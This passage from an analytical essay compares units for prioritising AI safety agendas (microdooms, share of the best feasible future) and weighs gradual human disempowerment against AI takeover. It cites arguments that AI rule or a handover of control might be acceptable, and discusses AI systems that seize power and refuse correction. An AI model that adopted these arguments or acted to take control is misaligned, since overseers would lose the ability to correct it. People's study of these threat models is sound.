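Another unit, the microdoom, measures the probability of a catastrophe but not its severity. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of an existential catastrophe, so an agenda that lowers the risk by one percentage point averts 10,000 microdooms.

The unit became known through rough estimates from around 2023 of how much one more person working on AI safety would achieve. The estimates assumed an existing workforce of about 350 people. In the first model, expanding the workforce to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and each new person would contribute equally, averting about 10 microdooms. In the second, benefits grow with the logarithm of the workforce and 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 points, so the next person would avert 49 microdooms. In the third, the existing workforce was already lowering the risk by 10 points,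 an average of 286 microdooms per person. But if a tenth of the people account for nine-tenths of that effect, the median is only 31.

All of these inputs were guesses, and the workforce figure is long out of date. The estimates also assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the most effective global health charities spend to save one, that would be worth $40 million. Critics replied that an enormous expected value calculated from such thin evidence shouldn't be taken literally.

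The more lasting argument for microdooms is that people can use them without agreeing about the value of the future. One person might expect 10^20 people to live if humanity survives, and another 10^40, but they can still agree that one project averts twice as many microdooms as another and is therefore twice as good.

To see when this works, write the value of a project as

reduction in probability × fraction of the future's value lost in the catastrophe × value of the future.

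Dividing the value of one project by the value of another cancels out the value of the future. The fraction of that value lost in a catastrophe cancels only if the two projects prevent equally bad catastrophes. If one catastrophe destroys all the value of the future and the other destroys half, averting one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance) of the first is worth as much as averting two of the second. People who disagree about the fraction lost will disagree about the projects, even if they agree on every probability.

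Probability is a sensible unit when there is only one outcome to prevent. In fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear industry that Jackson and colleagues describe, engineers start with one undesired event, such as damage to a reactor core, and work backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can then compare two safety systems by how much each lowers the probability of that event. A funder comparing takeover with disempowerment has at least two events to prevent.

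In the example, the funder first has to decide whether disempowerment is a doom. If it isn't, k is 0 and the agendas' expected values in percentage points are 2.4 for A, 0 for B and 1.2 for C, so A averts the most microdooms, 24,000. If complete disempowerment counts as a doom, and each point of influence preserved counts as one percentage point less of it, k is 1 and B averts the most, 40,000. Agenda C is best only when k is between 0.6 and 0.75, so it isn't best under either definition. Somebody who thinks disempowerment is about 70% as bad as extinction can't express this in microdooms.

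Another problem with microdooms is that the number a project averts depends on the other risks humanity faces, which would be true even if all catastrophes were equally bad. Suppose a project removes a 1% risk that an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity. If there are no other dangers, the probability of survival rises from 99% to 100%, so the project averts 10,000 microdooms. If AI also has a 99% chance of wiping out humanity, independently of any pandemic, the probability of survival rises only from 0.99% to 1%, so the same project averts 100 microdooms.

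Measuring the proportional change avoids part of this problem. The project multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.01 in both cases, so people who disagree about AI can agree on that figure. The other risks don't affect the ranking of projects against the same danger, because they shrink every project's effect by the same factor, but they can affect comparisons between dangers. When the risk from AI is 99%, lowering it to 98% raises the probability of survival from 0.99% to 1.98%. That is 99 times the gain from removing the pandemic risk, although each project lowers the risk it addresses by one percentage point.

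Other risks can also change k. Suppose the funder thinks an unrelated catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening if takeover is the true threat model, and no chance if gradual disempowerment is. Lowering the probability of takeover by a point then saves half as much value, so k doubles. If k was 0.5, it becomes 1, and the best agenda changes from A to B.

Later risks reduce the number of microdooms a project averts, just as simultaneous risks do. Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe in this decade from 10% to 9%. If the danger then ends, the project averts 10,000 microdooms. If each of the following nine decades also carries a 10% risk, the probability of surviving them all rises from about 34.9% to 35.3%, and the project averts about 3,900. Two people who agree about what a project does over the next ten years can therefore credit it with different numbers of microdooms because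 they disagree about later risks.

### Share of the best feasible future

The remaining unit can express outcomes between doom and success. It comes from the Better Futures essays by MacAskill and others. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, sets out the mathematics. Value here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The total extinction of life from Earth has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1, or 100%.

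The derivation sets aside value before 2100, on the longtermist view that nearly everything at stake lies later. The expected value of the future is then

P(survival) × EV(future if we survive) + P(non-survival) × EV(future if we don't).

If non-survival is worth 0, the second product disappears. The first can be split again, because humanity also has to survive the centuries after this one:

EV ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival later, given survival this century) × EV(future if we survive both periods).

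This is approximate because it ignores futures in which humanity survives this century but not the later ones. Forethought assumes that nobody can now affect the probability of later survival, so it is the same for every action being compared and can be dropped without changing their order. What remains is

EV ≈ S × F,

where S (Surviving) is the probability of surviving this century and F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future given survival in both periods.

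Forethought defines non-survival as an event this century that essentially guarantees a future of near-zero value (within 0.1 percentage points of 0). A cutoff of exactly 0 would not be useful, because a world ruled by misaligned AI would probably have at least a little positive or negative value, so preventing takeover would count as work on F. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over how good the future could be.

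The top of the scale therefore depends on who is using it. Suppose somebody learns that the best feasible future would be twice as good as they had thought, but still expects the same value from the future. Their F falls from 10% to 5%, although their expectations haven't become any worse. One person with fixed beliefs can still use the scale consistently, but two people's estimates of F are in the same unit only if they have similar views about how good the future could be. They might also disagree about S and F because they hold different moral views.

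With S at 80% and F at 10%, one more point of F is worth eight more points of S, as the previous section showed. Forethought prefers to compare proportional reductions in the two problems. The probability of non-survival is 20%, so reducing it by 1% adds 0.2 points to S and 0.02 points to the expected value. F is 90 points below its maximum, so closing 1% of that gap adds 0.9 points to F and 0.72 points to the expected value. The second gain in expected value is 36 times the first.

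The ratios of 8 and 36 come from the same estimates and differ only in what counts as an equal amount of progress. They also change a great deal with the estimates:

| S | F | Value of a point of F, in points of S | Value of 1% off the F shortfall, relative to 1% off non-survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

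None of these ratios measures what money can achieve. Forethought puts the scale of the flourishing problem at around 100 times that of the survival problem. It also guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel.

### Where disempowerment falls on the scale

The S × F model classifies gradual disempowerment by how much value it would leave, which is disputed. If it leaves 0.05% of the value of the best feasible future, it is within 0.1 points of 0 and counts as non-survival, as extinction does. If it leaves 5%, humanity has survived but F is low. An agenda that prevents disempowerment is therefore work on survival in the first case and on flourishing in the second, even if people lose their influence in the same way.

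An outcome's label matters less than how much value it leaves. Suppose that takeover leaves nothing and that a future in which people keep their influence is worth 10% of the best feasible future. Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. The same reduction for complete disempowerment adds 0.0995% if disempowerment leaves 0.05%, and 0.05% if it leaves 5%. If value is also linear in influence, k is 0.995 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the funder should choose agenda B in the first and agenda A in the second. Unlike microdooms, this unit also allows intermediate values of k.

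The value of k depends on how good a future people would create if they kept their influence. If that future were worth 50% instead of 10%, and disempowerment still left 5%, k would be 0.9. So a funder who is pessimistic about what people would do with their influence should give less weight to preserving it, compared with preventing takeover. If people would create a future worth only 4%, disempowerment would be an improvement and k would be negative.

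Treating everything below 0.1% as 0 is harmless when F is 10%, because the error is at most a hundredth of the value of the future being saved. When F is 1%, as in the last row of the table, the error can be as much as a tenth of that value.

### What a rescue saves

A world that comes close to catastrophe is probably not average, though the S × F model seems to imply that preventing a catastrophe saves a future of average value. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

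Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The probability that we are in the badly run world is

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%,

and the expected value of the future we saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Raising S by one point is therefore worth about a fifth of what the 10% figure suggested. (The gap is larger if we apply the definition of F strictly. Worlds that survive are more often well run, so the expected value of the future *given* survival is about 12%, not 10%.)

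The 1.9% figure is based on the assumption that the intervention prevents the same proportion of catastrophes in both kinds of world, which won't hold for some agendas. For example, one agenda might work only where developers are careful and remove the whole 2% risk in the well-run world, while another lowers the risk in the badly run world from 38% to 36%. Each lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, but the first saves futures worth 19% and the second futures worth 1%.

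Risk and value might also be correlated in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how much capability developers could get from a given amount of computing power. If they could get a lot, AI might advance faster and be more likely to take over, but a civilization that avoided takeover could create more value with the same computers. Preventing a takeover would then be evidence that the future is worth more than average. Forethought finds the argument about badly run worlds stronger but calls the question debatable.

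Preventing a takeover leads to whatever future the world would otherwise have had, but the funder's calculation of k assumed that this future would be flourishing, which the standard gamble valued at 1. If that future is worth only 0.5, removing a point of takeover probability is worth 0.005 instead of 0.01. If a point of influence is still worth 0.007, k doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 and B becomes the best agenda, even though the funder's view of how bad extinction and disempowerment are hasn't changed.

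### Where to put zero

The S × F model also needs a zero point, which is harder to set if humanity has possible successors. Forethought thinks that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization. It also estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. So a pandemic that killed every human might still leave a valuable future, whereas an AI that took over and spread through space could crowd out these successors.

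This example uses invented numbers to show how aliens could affect the value of the future. Suppose humanity would create 10% of the value of the best feasible future if it had this part of the universe to itself. If life from Earth died out, aliens would settle half of the same space and use it as well as humanity would, producing 5%. If both civilizations expanded, they would divide the disputed half equally and together still produce 10%. An AI that wanted only something worthless, such as paperclips, would also get half of the disputed space, leaving the aliens with a quarter of the total, where they would produce 2.5%.

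| What happens on Earth | Total value | Measured from extinction | Measured from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives and expands | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Life from Earth dies out | 5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| A worthless AI takes over and expands | 2.5% | −2.5% | 0 |

Forethought's original definition sets the value of extinction at 0. On that scale, takeover is worth −2.5%, which is more than 0.1 points from 0, so it technically counts as survival. Forethought therefore suggests setting the value of takeover by a worthless AI at 0 instead. In this example, however, extinction would then be worth 2.5% and count as survival.

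No choice of zero makes both extinction and takeover worth nothing, so the product S × F can't describe them both as non-survival. The differences between outcomes stay the same wherever the zero is. On either scale, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.05% of the best feasible future, and lowering the probability of takeover by the same amount is worth 0.075%. A funder who accepts these numbers can still use the best feasible future as a unit, but has to value extinction and takeover separately and add the results instead of multiplying S by F.

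## How bad gradual disempowerment is compared with takeover

In any of these units, k depends on how much is lost in each catastrophe. On the scale from the standard gamble, a flourishing future is worth 1 and human extinction 0. Let D be the value of a future in which people have gradually lost all their influence, and T the value of a future after a takeover. If every point of influence matters equally, then

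k = (1 − D) / (1 − T).

With D = 0.3 and T = 0, k is 0.7, as before. If D is lower than T, k is above 1, and gradual disempowerment is worse than takeover.

Arguments about how likely each account of the danger is to be right affect the credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Some claims about probability affect k instead, because D is an average over everything that might happen once people have lost their influence. The chance that people would then die out, for example, is part of D.

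### Whether people survive

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction or something similar. People need a lot of land, energy and raw materials to live well, and they would have permanently lost the means to secure these anywhere. AI systems could outbid them, making necessities unaffordable even while the economy grew, though some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, because people would be a small and shrinking share of their customers.

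The other part of the argument is that rulers were less cruel than they might have been because they depended on people, such as soldiers, who could refuse orders. Ideologies also depended on people, and one that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. If AI does the work, the policing and the spreading of ideas, these limits no longer hold.

This shows that extinction is possible, but not how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them. The funder can't use this figure for D because it is the probability that people both lose control and die out, and the funder's credence already covers the loss of control.

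Suppose the funder values comfortable survival without influence at 0.5, and takeover means extinction. If q is the chance that people die out after losing their influence, then D is 0.5 × (1 − q) and k is 0.5 + 0.5q. Agenda A (alignment research) is best if q is below 20%, C (monitoring) is best if q is between 20% and 50%, and B (institutional safeguards) is best if q is above 50%.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the economic part of this story. It argues that some people would still own capital when wages disappeared, that AI could invest it for them, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. The notes conclude that power would probably end up with a few people rather than with none. Their rough guess is that universal disempowerment, despite developers having solved the technical problem of alignment, is ten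 times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That guess should lower the credence in gradual disempowerment. It should not change D unless the funder also counts rule by a few people as gradual disempowerment, in which case D has to include the value of living under them.

### Whether people can regain their influence

Disempowerment is much less serious if people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts it as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. Dependence on AI, or a period in which AI makes the decisions, doesn't meet that standard.

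Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be effectively irreversible because people would also lose the usual means of correcting a society's course. Workers would gain no leverage by striking if nobody needed their labor, and a government that could predict unrest could stop a protest before it began.

If D is 0.3 when the loss is permanent, even a modest chance of recovery changes the funder's choice. Suppose people have a 20% chance of regaining their influence and then building a flourishing future. If the time before recovery hardly matters compared with what follows, D is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If takeover still means extinction, k then falls from 0.7 to 0.56, and the funder's best agenda changes from C to A. Any chance of recovery above about 14% has this effect.

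A funder who defines the threat model as a *permanent* loss has to leave this chance out of D, since it has already lowered the credence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, which could also be double counted. If they respond before losing their influence, the catastrophe never happens, so that possibility belongs in the credence or the estimate of what an agenda adds, and only recovery after the catastrophe raises D.

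### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An AI that shared their aims could handle hard problems better and so give them more control over outcomes. On this view, not handing control to such a system could be "a grave mistake".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, and describes how humanity might keep the second without the first. For example, a patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the scalpel to gain more control over their health.

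A patient who relies on a surgeon chose that surgeon and can choose another next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as the important difference between such reliance and disempowerment. The paper uses "human agency" to mean the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The worry is that people permanently lose the means of revising those arrangements, not that AI does something people used to do.

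The two sides are closer than they first appear. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, and they accept that restricting AI will often sacrifice value. They concede that a future where AI produces most culture, still for a human audience, is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Their concern is that people would be less able to steer culture if it began to harm them. So even somebody who cares only about welfare has a reason to want people to keep their influence, in case AI systems turn out to be less well aligned than they seemed.

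This affects what the funder counts as a point of influence. If the funder measures influence by the share of decisions that people make themselves, agenda B gets credit for keeping officials in jobs that a trustworthy AI would do better. If the funder measures it by people's ability to overrule and replace the systems that decide for them, B gets credit only for protecting that ability. The funder's estimate of 10 points for B, and the value of each point, could differ a lot between the two measures.

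### Whether the successors' lives count

Some people defend peaceful disempowerment even when the AI systems don't share human aims. They argue that, from an impartial point of view, everyone's interests count equally, and AI systems may have interests. The European aristocracy lost power during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. Individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and many other people gained. Humans could likewise live well on their property in a world run mostly by AI, as retirees do now, while AI systems pursued their own projects.

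The argument holds only if AI systems keep respecting human property. Critics reply that chimpanzees could not have drawn up a law that kept humans out of their forests. If AI systems invest better than people do, they might also end up owning nearly everything without breaking any law. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that uses the aristocracy for nearly the opposite purpose. Millidge points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong starting position, so owning capital may not protect people either. The two uses are compatible, because Millidge argues that a powerful group can lose its position, and the impartial argument is that the loss need not be bad.

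The argument also holds only if the AI systems' lives have value. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy devoted almost entirely to AI operations, with vast computing facilities working toward goals that mean nothing to people. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a civilization that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness, which he called a "Disneyland with no children". If nobody experiences anything in such a world, little offsets the human loss, even from an impartial view.

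Valuing the successors may not change k, because a takeover may leave successors too. With D = 0.3 and T = 0, disempowerment loses 0.7 and takeover loses 1. If the AI civilization makes up for half the loss in each case, the losses are 0.35 and 0.5, and k is still 0.7. The value of k changes only if the successors are better in one case than the other. If they make up for half the loss after gradual disempowerment and none of it after a takeover, k is 0.35 and agenda A is best. In the reverse case, k is 1.4 and agenda B is best.

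AI successors might be better after a gradual process than after a takeover, partly because systems that trade with people and obey the law are probably less hostile than those that seize power. But long competition might favor systems that pursue only growth, while an AI that took over could, with luck, have learned some human values.

### Whether self-government matters in itself

Bales asks whether powerful AI would cause disempowerment and mostly sets aside how bad that would be. How bad it would be depends on moral assumptions, which a few remarks in the paper help identify.

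How bad disempowerment is depends partly on who loses control. A cruel dictator losing power to an AI system is different from a democracy losing it. It also depends on whether the power is legitimate. A basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit, has power over them but doesn't disempower them. Some philosophers hold that people are dominated whenever someone could control them illegitimately, even if no one ever does. On this view, even a kind AI ruler wrongs people to some degree. Bales thinks that power over people can be domination even when it benefits them, and that the harm then has to be weighed against the benefits. This is compatible with a D well above 0, but also with one well below 1.

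Sean Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* gives a reason to count disempowerment as a loss even when an AI would govern better. Donahue argues that the common objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, may not apply to AI, but that AI rule would still deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) raises a similar worry about individuals losing the ability to decide what to believe, what to value and whom to love, which it treats as in many ways essential to being human. These losses are different, because people might run their own lives freely in a world whose direction they cannot affect. In that case only Donahue's argument applies.

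How much the loss matters may also depend on how much of the universe we ought to use well. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People could flourish, but they would have no say in almost all of what happened. Two people could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree widely about D. If a flourishing Earth is most of what matters, D is close to 1. If value keeps growing with the resources put to good use, humanity has kept a tiny fraction of what it could have had, and D is close to 0 unless the AI civilization is itself good.

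Bales adds that the answer may depend on whether such a society already exists. If it does, it might be fair for AI systems to have most of the influence, provided they have moral status and greatly outnumber people. That doesn't make it desirable to create such a society. Human control may also have a moral downside. In an abstract listed on PhilPeople, Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

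### Whether takeover by people would be worse

The value of T is equally disputable. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that a person or small group who used AI to take over the world might well do more harm than an AI that took over for itself.

Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behavior and can monitor them far more closely. People are also more likely than AI systems to be vengeful or sadistic, which could lead to futures worse than extinction. An AI capable of taking over would probably be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

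The comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, rather than between an average AI and an average person. This is the main difficulty, and Davidson discusses it at length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of possible AI systems would create a future worth 0.8 if they ruled and 10% would create one worth nothing. Of people, 90% would create a future worth 0.5 and 10% one worth 0.2. The AI systems are better on average, by 0.72 to 0.47. Now suppose that, given the chance, the worse kind of ruler seizes power 50% of the time and the better kind 1% of the time. About 85% of those who seize power are then of the worse kind. The average future is worth 0.12 under AI and 0.25 under people, because the AI systems vary more in how good a future they would create.

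Davidson replies that seizing power shows mainly that a system won't accept correction or respect the law, and only secondarily that its long-term goals are bad. Training could give a system good long-term goals but fail to make it accept correction and respect the law. If both kinds of AI in the example seized power equally often, those that did would still average 0.72.

Another objection is that today's pleasant chatbots are poor evidence about future systems. Developers may train those mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less attention to kindness and honesty. Davidson accepts that such systems could waste large parts of the future, but still leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. (Davidson also allows that a human ruler living in abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone.)

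If D stays at 0.3, increasing T from 0 to 0.12 raises k from 0.7 to about 0.8, which is enough to make B the best agenda. With T at 0.72, k would be 2.5. But Davidson mostly considers what the ruler would do with the future, and someone who thinks killing everyone alive today is a terrible wrong, whatever comes afterwards, would put T much lower.

Takeover by people is a separate threat model and should have its own credence. It is also relevant to gradual disempowerment if that process ends with a few owners in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that such owners could gain power without trying to, as markets and culture pushed everyone else aside. They would not have been selected for ruthlessness as coup leaders are, which is a reason to expect somewhat better of them.

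### The 2026 dispute over human control

The value of human control became a public issue among AI companies in November 2026. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. The report also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored leaving "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Supporters of this view say that, similarly, people should drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had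 often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event.

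Amodei responded to the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that the post's author wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), also by Mills, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its reporting. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

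Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly oppose letting AI run society, but they have commercial reasons to say so, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would rank the outcomes. The harder question is when a series of completed tasks amounts to governing. Drafting a budget is one task, but if legislators can no longer understand the AI's budget well enough to change it, they have lost influence over the state.

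Some of the argument is about what is possible rather than what is good. In a lecture later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. Ball said people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls a handover deeply unwanted, but knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

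*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation in which an employee of a large AI laboratory came closer to answering the funder's question. The employee expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. They did not prefer this outcome, but considered it "still much better" than everyone dying. So the employee's value for D is between 0 and 1, and probably not close to 0. Finding the number would require a standard gamble.

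Taken literally, Amodei's "never" is incompatible with any such number, because it means that no gain in security, even a lower risk of extinction, could make up for a loss of self-determination. It is more naturally read as a rule about how a society should make decisions. Like the rule against gambling with other people's lives, it doesn't settle the value of D.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

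It is a question of fact whether people would still be fed in an economy that no longer needs them, whether they could take back control after years of depending on AI, and whether those who keep influence actually use it to correct mistakes. Economists could learn something about the first question from how landowners, pensioners and the citizens of oil states have fared, though none of these groups has faced a more capable competitor. Research on AI systems' goals could show what they would do with power, including whether training can give them decent values even when it fails to make them accept correction.

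Evidence can't show whether it is bad for a well-fed population to have no say in its future, or how much an AI's happiness counts compared with a person's. It also can't show whether a good galaxy without people makes up for their deaths, or whether a flourishing Earth is nearly enough.

Whether AI systems have experiences is harder to classify, because it seems to be a question of fact but researchers may never agree on what would count as an answer. Another abstract on Bales's PhilPeople page predicts that some people will bond emotionally with AI systems and believe they are conscious, that others will find the idea absurd, and that the disagreement could be deep and hard to resolve.

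Funders who disagree about the moral worth of self-government may still choose the same agenda. Suppose two funders agree that takeover means extinction, but one values comfortable survival without influence at 0.5 and the other at 0.1. If people are certain to survive gradual disempowerment, the first funder chooses agenda A and the second chooses B. If both learn that gradual disempowerment would more likely than not end in extinction, k is above 0.75 for each of them and both choose B.

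## Comparing value across rival moral theories

Two funders who disagree about self-government can each work out k from their own values, but a single funder torn between their views has to combine two sets of values. The usual proposal is to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, and to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons to choose it if that theory is true. The rule uses the same formula as credence-weighted prioritization, with moral theories in place of threat models and choiceworthiness in place of help. *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, devotes a chapter to this rule.

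The rule is attractive because it accounts for how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden imagines someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Following the most likely theory would ignore how bad the abortion would be if the other theory were true. Expected choiceworthiness takes this into account, but only if one theory's "slightly better" and the other's "monstrous" are on the same scale. How to put them on one scale is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

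### Average and total utilitarianism

Hedden illustrates the problem with two similar theories. Only happiness matters in both, but total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's happiness and average utilitarianism by happiness per person. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, which is now x. The total would rise by 6 billion x, and the average would fall by half of x. If we put these numbers straight into the formula, the policy wins unless the credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion, a result Hedden calls crazy.

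Multiplying all the values of average utilitarianism by a large number would avoid this result, and it is legitimate because it doesn't change how the theory ranks worlds and gambles. But the answer then depends on the multiplier. If it is 6 billion, the two theories assign the same value to making everyone in today's population happier, and the policy has the higher expected value when the credence in total utilitarianism is above one third. If it is 24 billion, they assign the same value to making everyone in the larger population happier, and the credence has to be above two thirds.

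Hedden shows that looking for points of agreement can even lead to a contradiction. Take three worlds with one inhabitant each, whose happiness is 10, 4 or 2. Average and total utilitarianism agree that the step from 4 to 10 is worth three times the step from 2 to 4. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once suggested using such agreement to align theories, by giving the three worlds the same values under both. But the theories also agree on the ratio when each world has two inhabitants, both with that world's level of happiness. If the values match in the one-person worlds, the two-person worlds have values of 10, 4 and 2 under average utilitarianism and 20, 8 and 4 under total utilitarianism. Aligning the theories in one set of worlds therefore misaligns them in the other. Sepielli has since given up the proposal.

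### The sceptics' argument

Some philosophers conclude that the numbers can't be added at all. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) quotes several of them. John Broome points out that total utilitarianism measures value in well-being and average utilitarianism in well-being per person. He likens averaging the two to averaging a distance and a speed. Edward Gracely, who considers a similar pair of theories, argues that wrongness has no scale outside each theory's ranking. Hedden argues that nothing in the theories determines how to compare them, so any exchange rate is arbitrary.

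James Hudson gave the sharpest version of the argument in 1989. In his example, someone has a credence of 0.6 that pleasure is the only good and 0.4 that self-realization is. One act produces 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realization, and another produces 9 and 30. The second act has the higher expected value if a unit of self-realization is worth more than about a nineteenth of a unit of pleasure. But the person is certain that there is no exchange rate between the two goods, because on either theory one of them is worthless.

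Broome's comparison proves less than it seems to, because the fruit grower can convert both degrees and millimeters into an amount of fruit. Hudson's case is harder because a moral theory is already an account of what ultimately has value, so there is nothing further to convert its results into.

### Comparisons through shared principles

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, replies that some theories share enough content to be comparable. In Tarsney's example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good but doesn't know whether beauty is good as well. She divides her credence between a theory that counts only pleasure and a theory that counts both. Since she has no doubts about pleasure, a unit of it can have the same value under both theories. The theory that counts both also contains an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty. If p is her credence in the pleasure-only theory, and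 a unit of beauty is the amount worth one unit of pleasure on the other theory, the expected value of an option is

pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

If p is 0.7, an option that yields 10 units of pleasure is better than one that yields 6 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty, because their expected values are 10 and 9 respectively.

This also suggests an answer to Hudson. If the person in Hudson's case gives some credence to a theory on which pleasure and self-realization are both good, that theory gives an exchange rate between them. But Tarsney requires all such mixed theories to imply the same rate, and they may not. It would also be odd for a theory with a credence of 1% to settle how two much more likely theories compare.

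The shared principle need not be about value. Tarsney describes David, who believes in absolute duties and thinks a duty binds him whenever he believes it is more likely than not to apply. David must decide whether to kill Thomas to save ten people. Suppose he is 70% sure that Thomas is an innocent threat, and 60% sure that killing innocent threats is forbidden even to save ten people. If the two questions are independent, there is a 42% chance that killing Thomas would break an absolute duty, so his rule permits it. David can apply the rule he uses for factual doubts to his moral doubts too, without comparing value across moral theories.

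More often, the content of the theories settles the comparison only in part. Simone, another of Tarsney's characters, is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. How that theory compares with utilitarianism depends on the reasoning behind it. It gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does if deprivation is an evil beyond the suffering it causes, but gives everyone else less if the reason is that well-off people have a weaker claim on others. If the theory offers no explanation, Tarsney thinks we can still say that it gives the badly off between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism does. That range would settle many of Simone's decisions, though not all.

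Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may turn out to be "few, small, and far between", and argues only that failures in some cases are no reason to give up where comparison is possible. People can also find values such as duties to family and to country incomparable within a single theory, but nobody infers from this that investors shouldn't compare expected returns.

Riedener asks what could make even Clara's comparison true. Suppose pleasure is in fact the only good. It is hard to see what fact about the world would determine how valuable pleasure would have been if beauty had been good too. One can believe that pleasure is good without believing that there are facts about its value under false theories.

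### Starting from decisions under uncertainty

Riedener's own approach starts from what a morally uncertain person ought to prefer. Jacob Ross, whom Hedden quotes, had suggested something similar. Suppose someone claims that the choice between veal and a vegetarian wrap matters 100 times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality. According to Ross, this means, among other things, that a person torn between the two theories should order the wrap if their credence in Singer's is above 1%.

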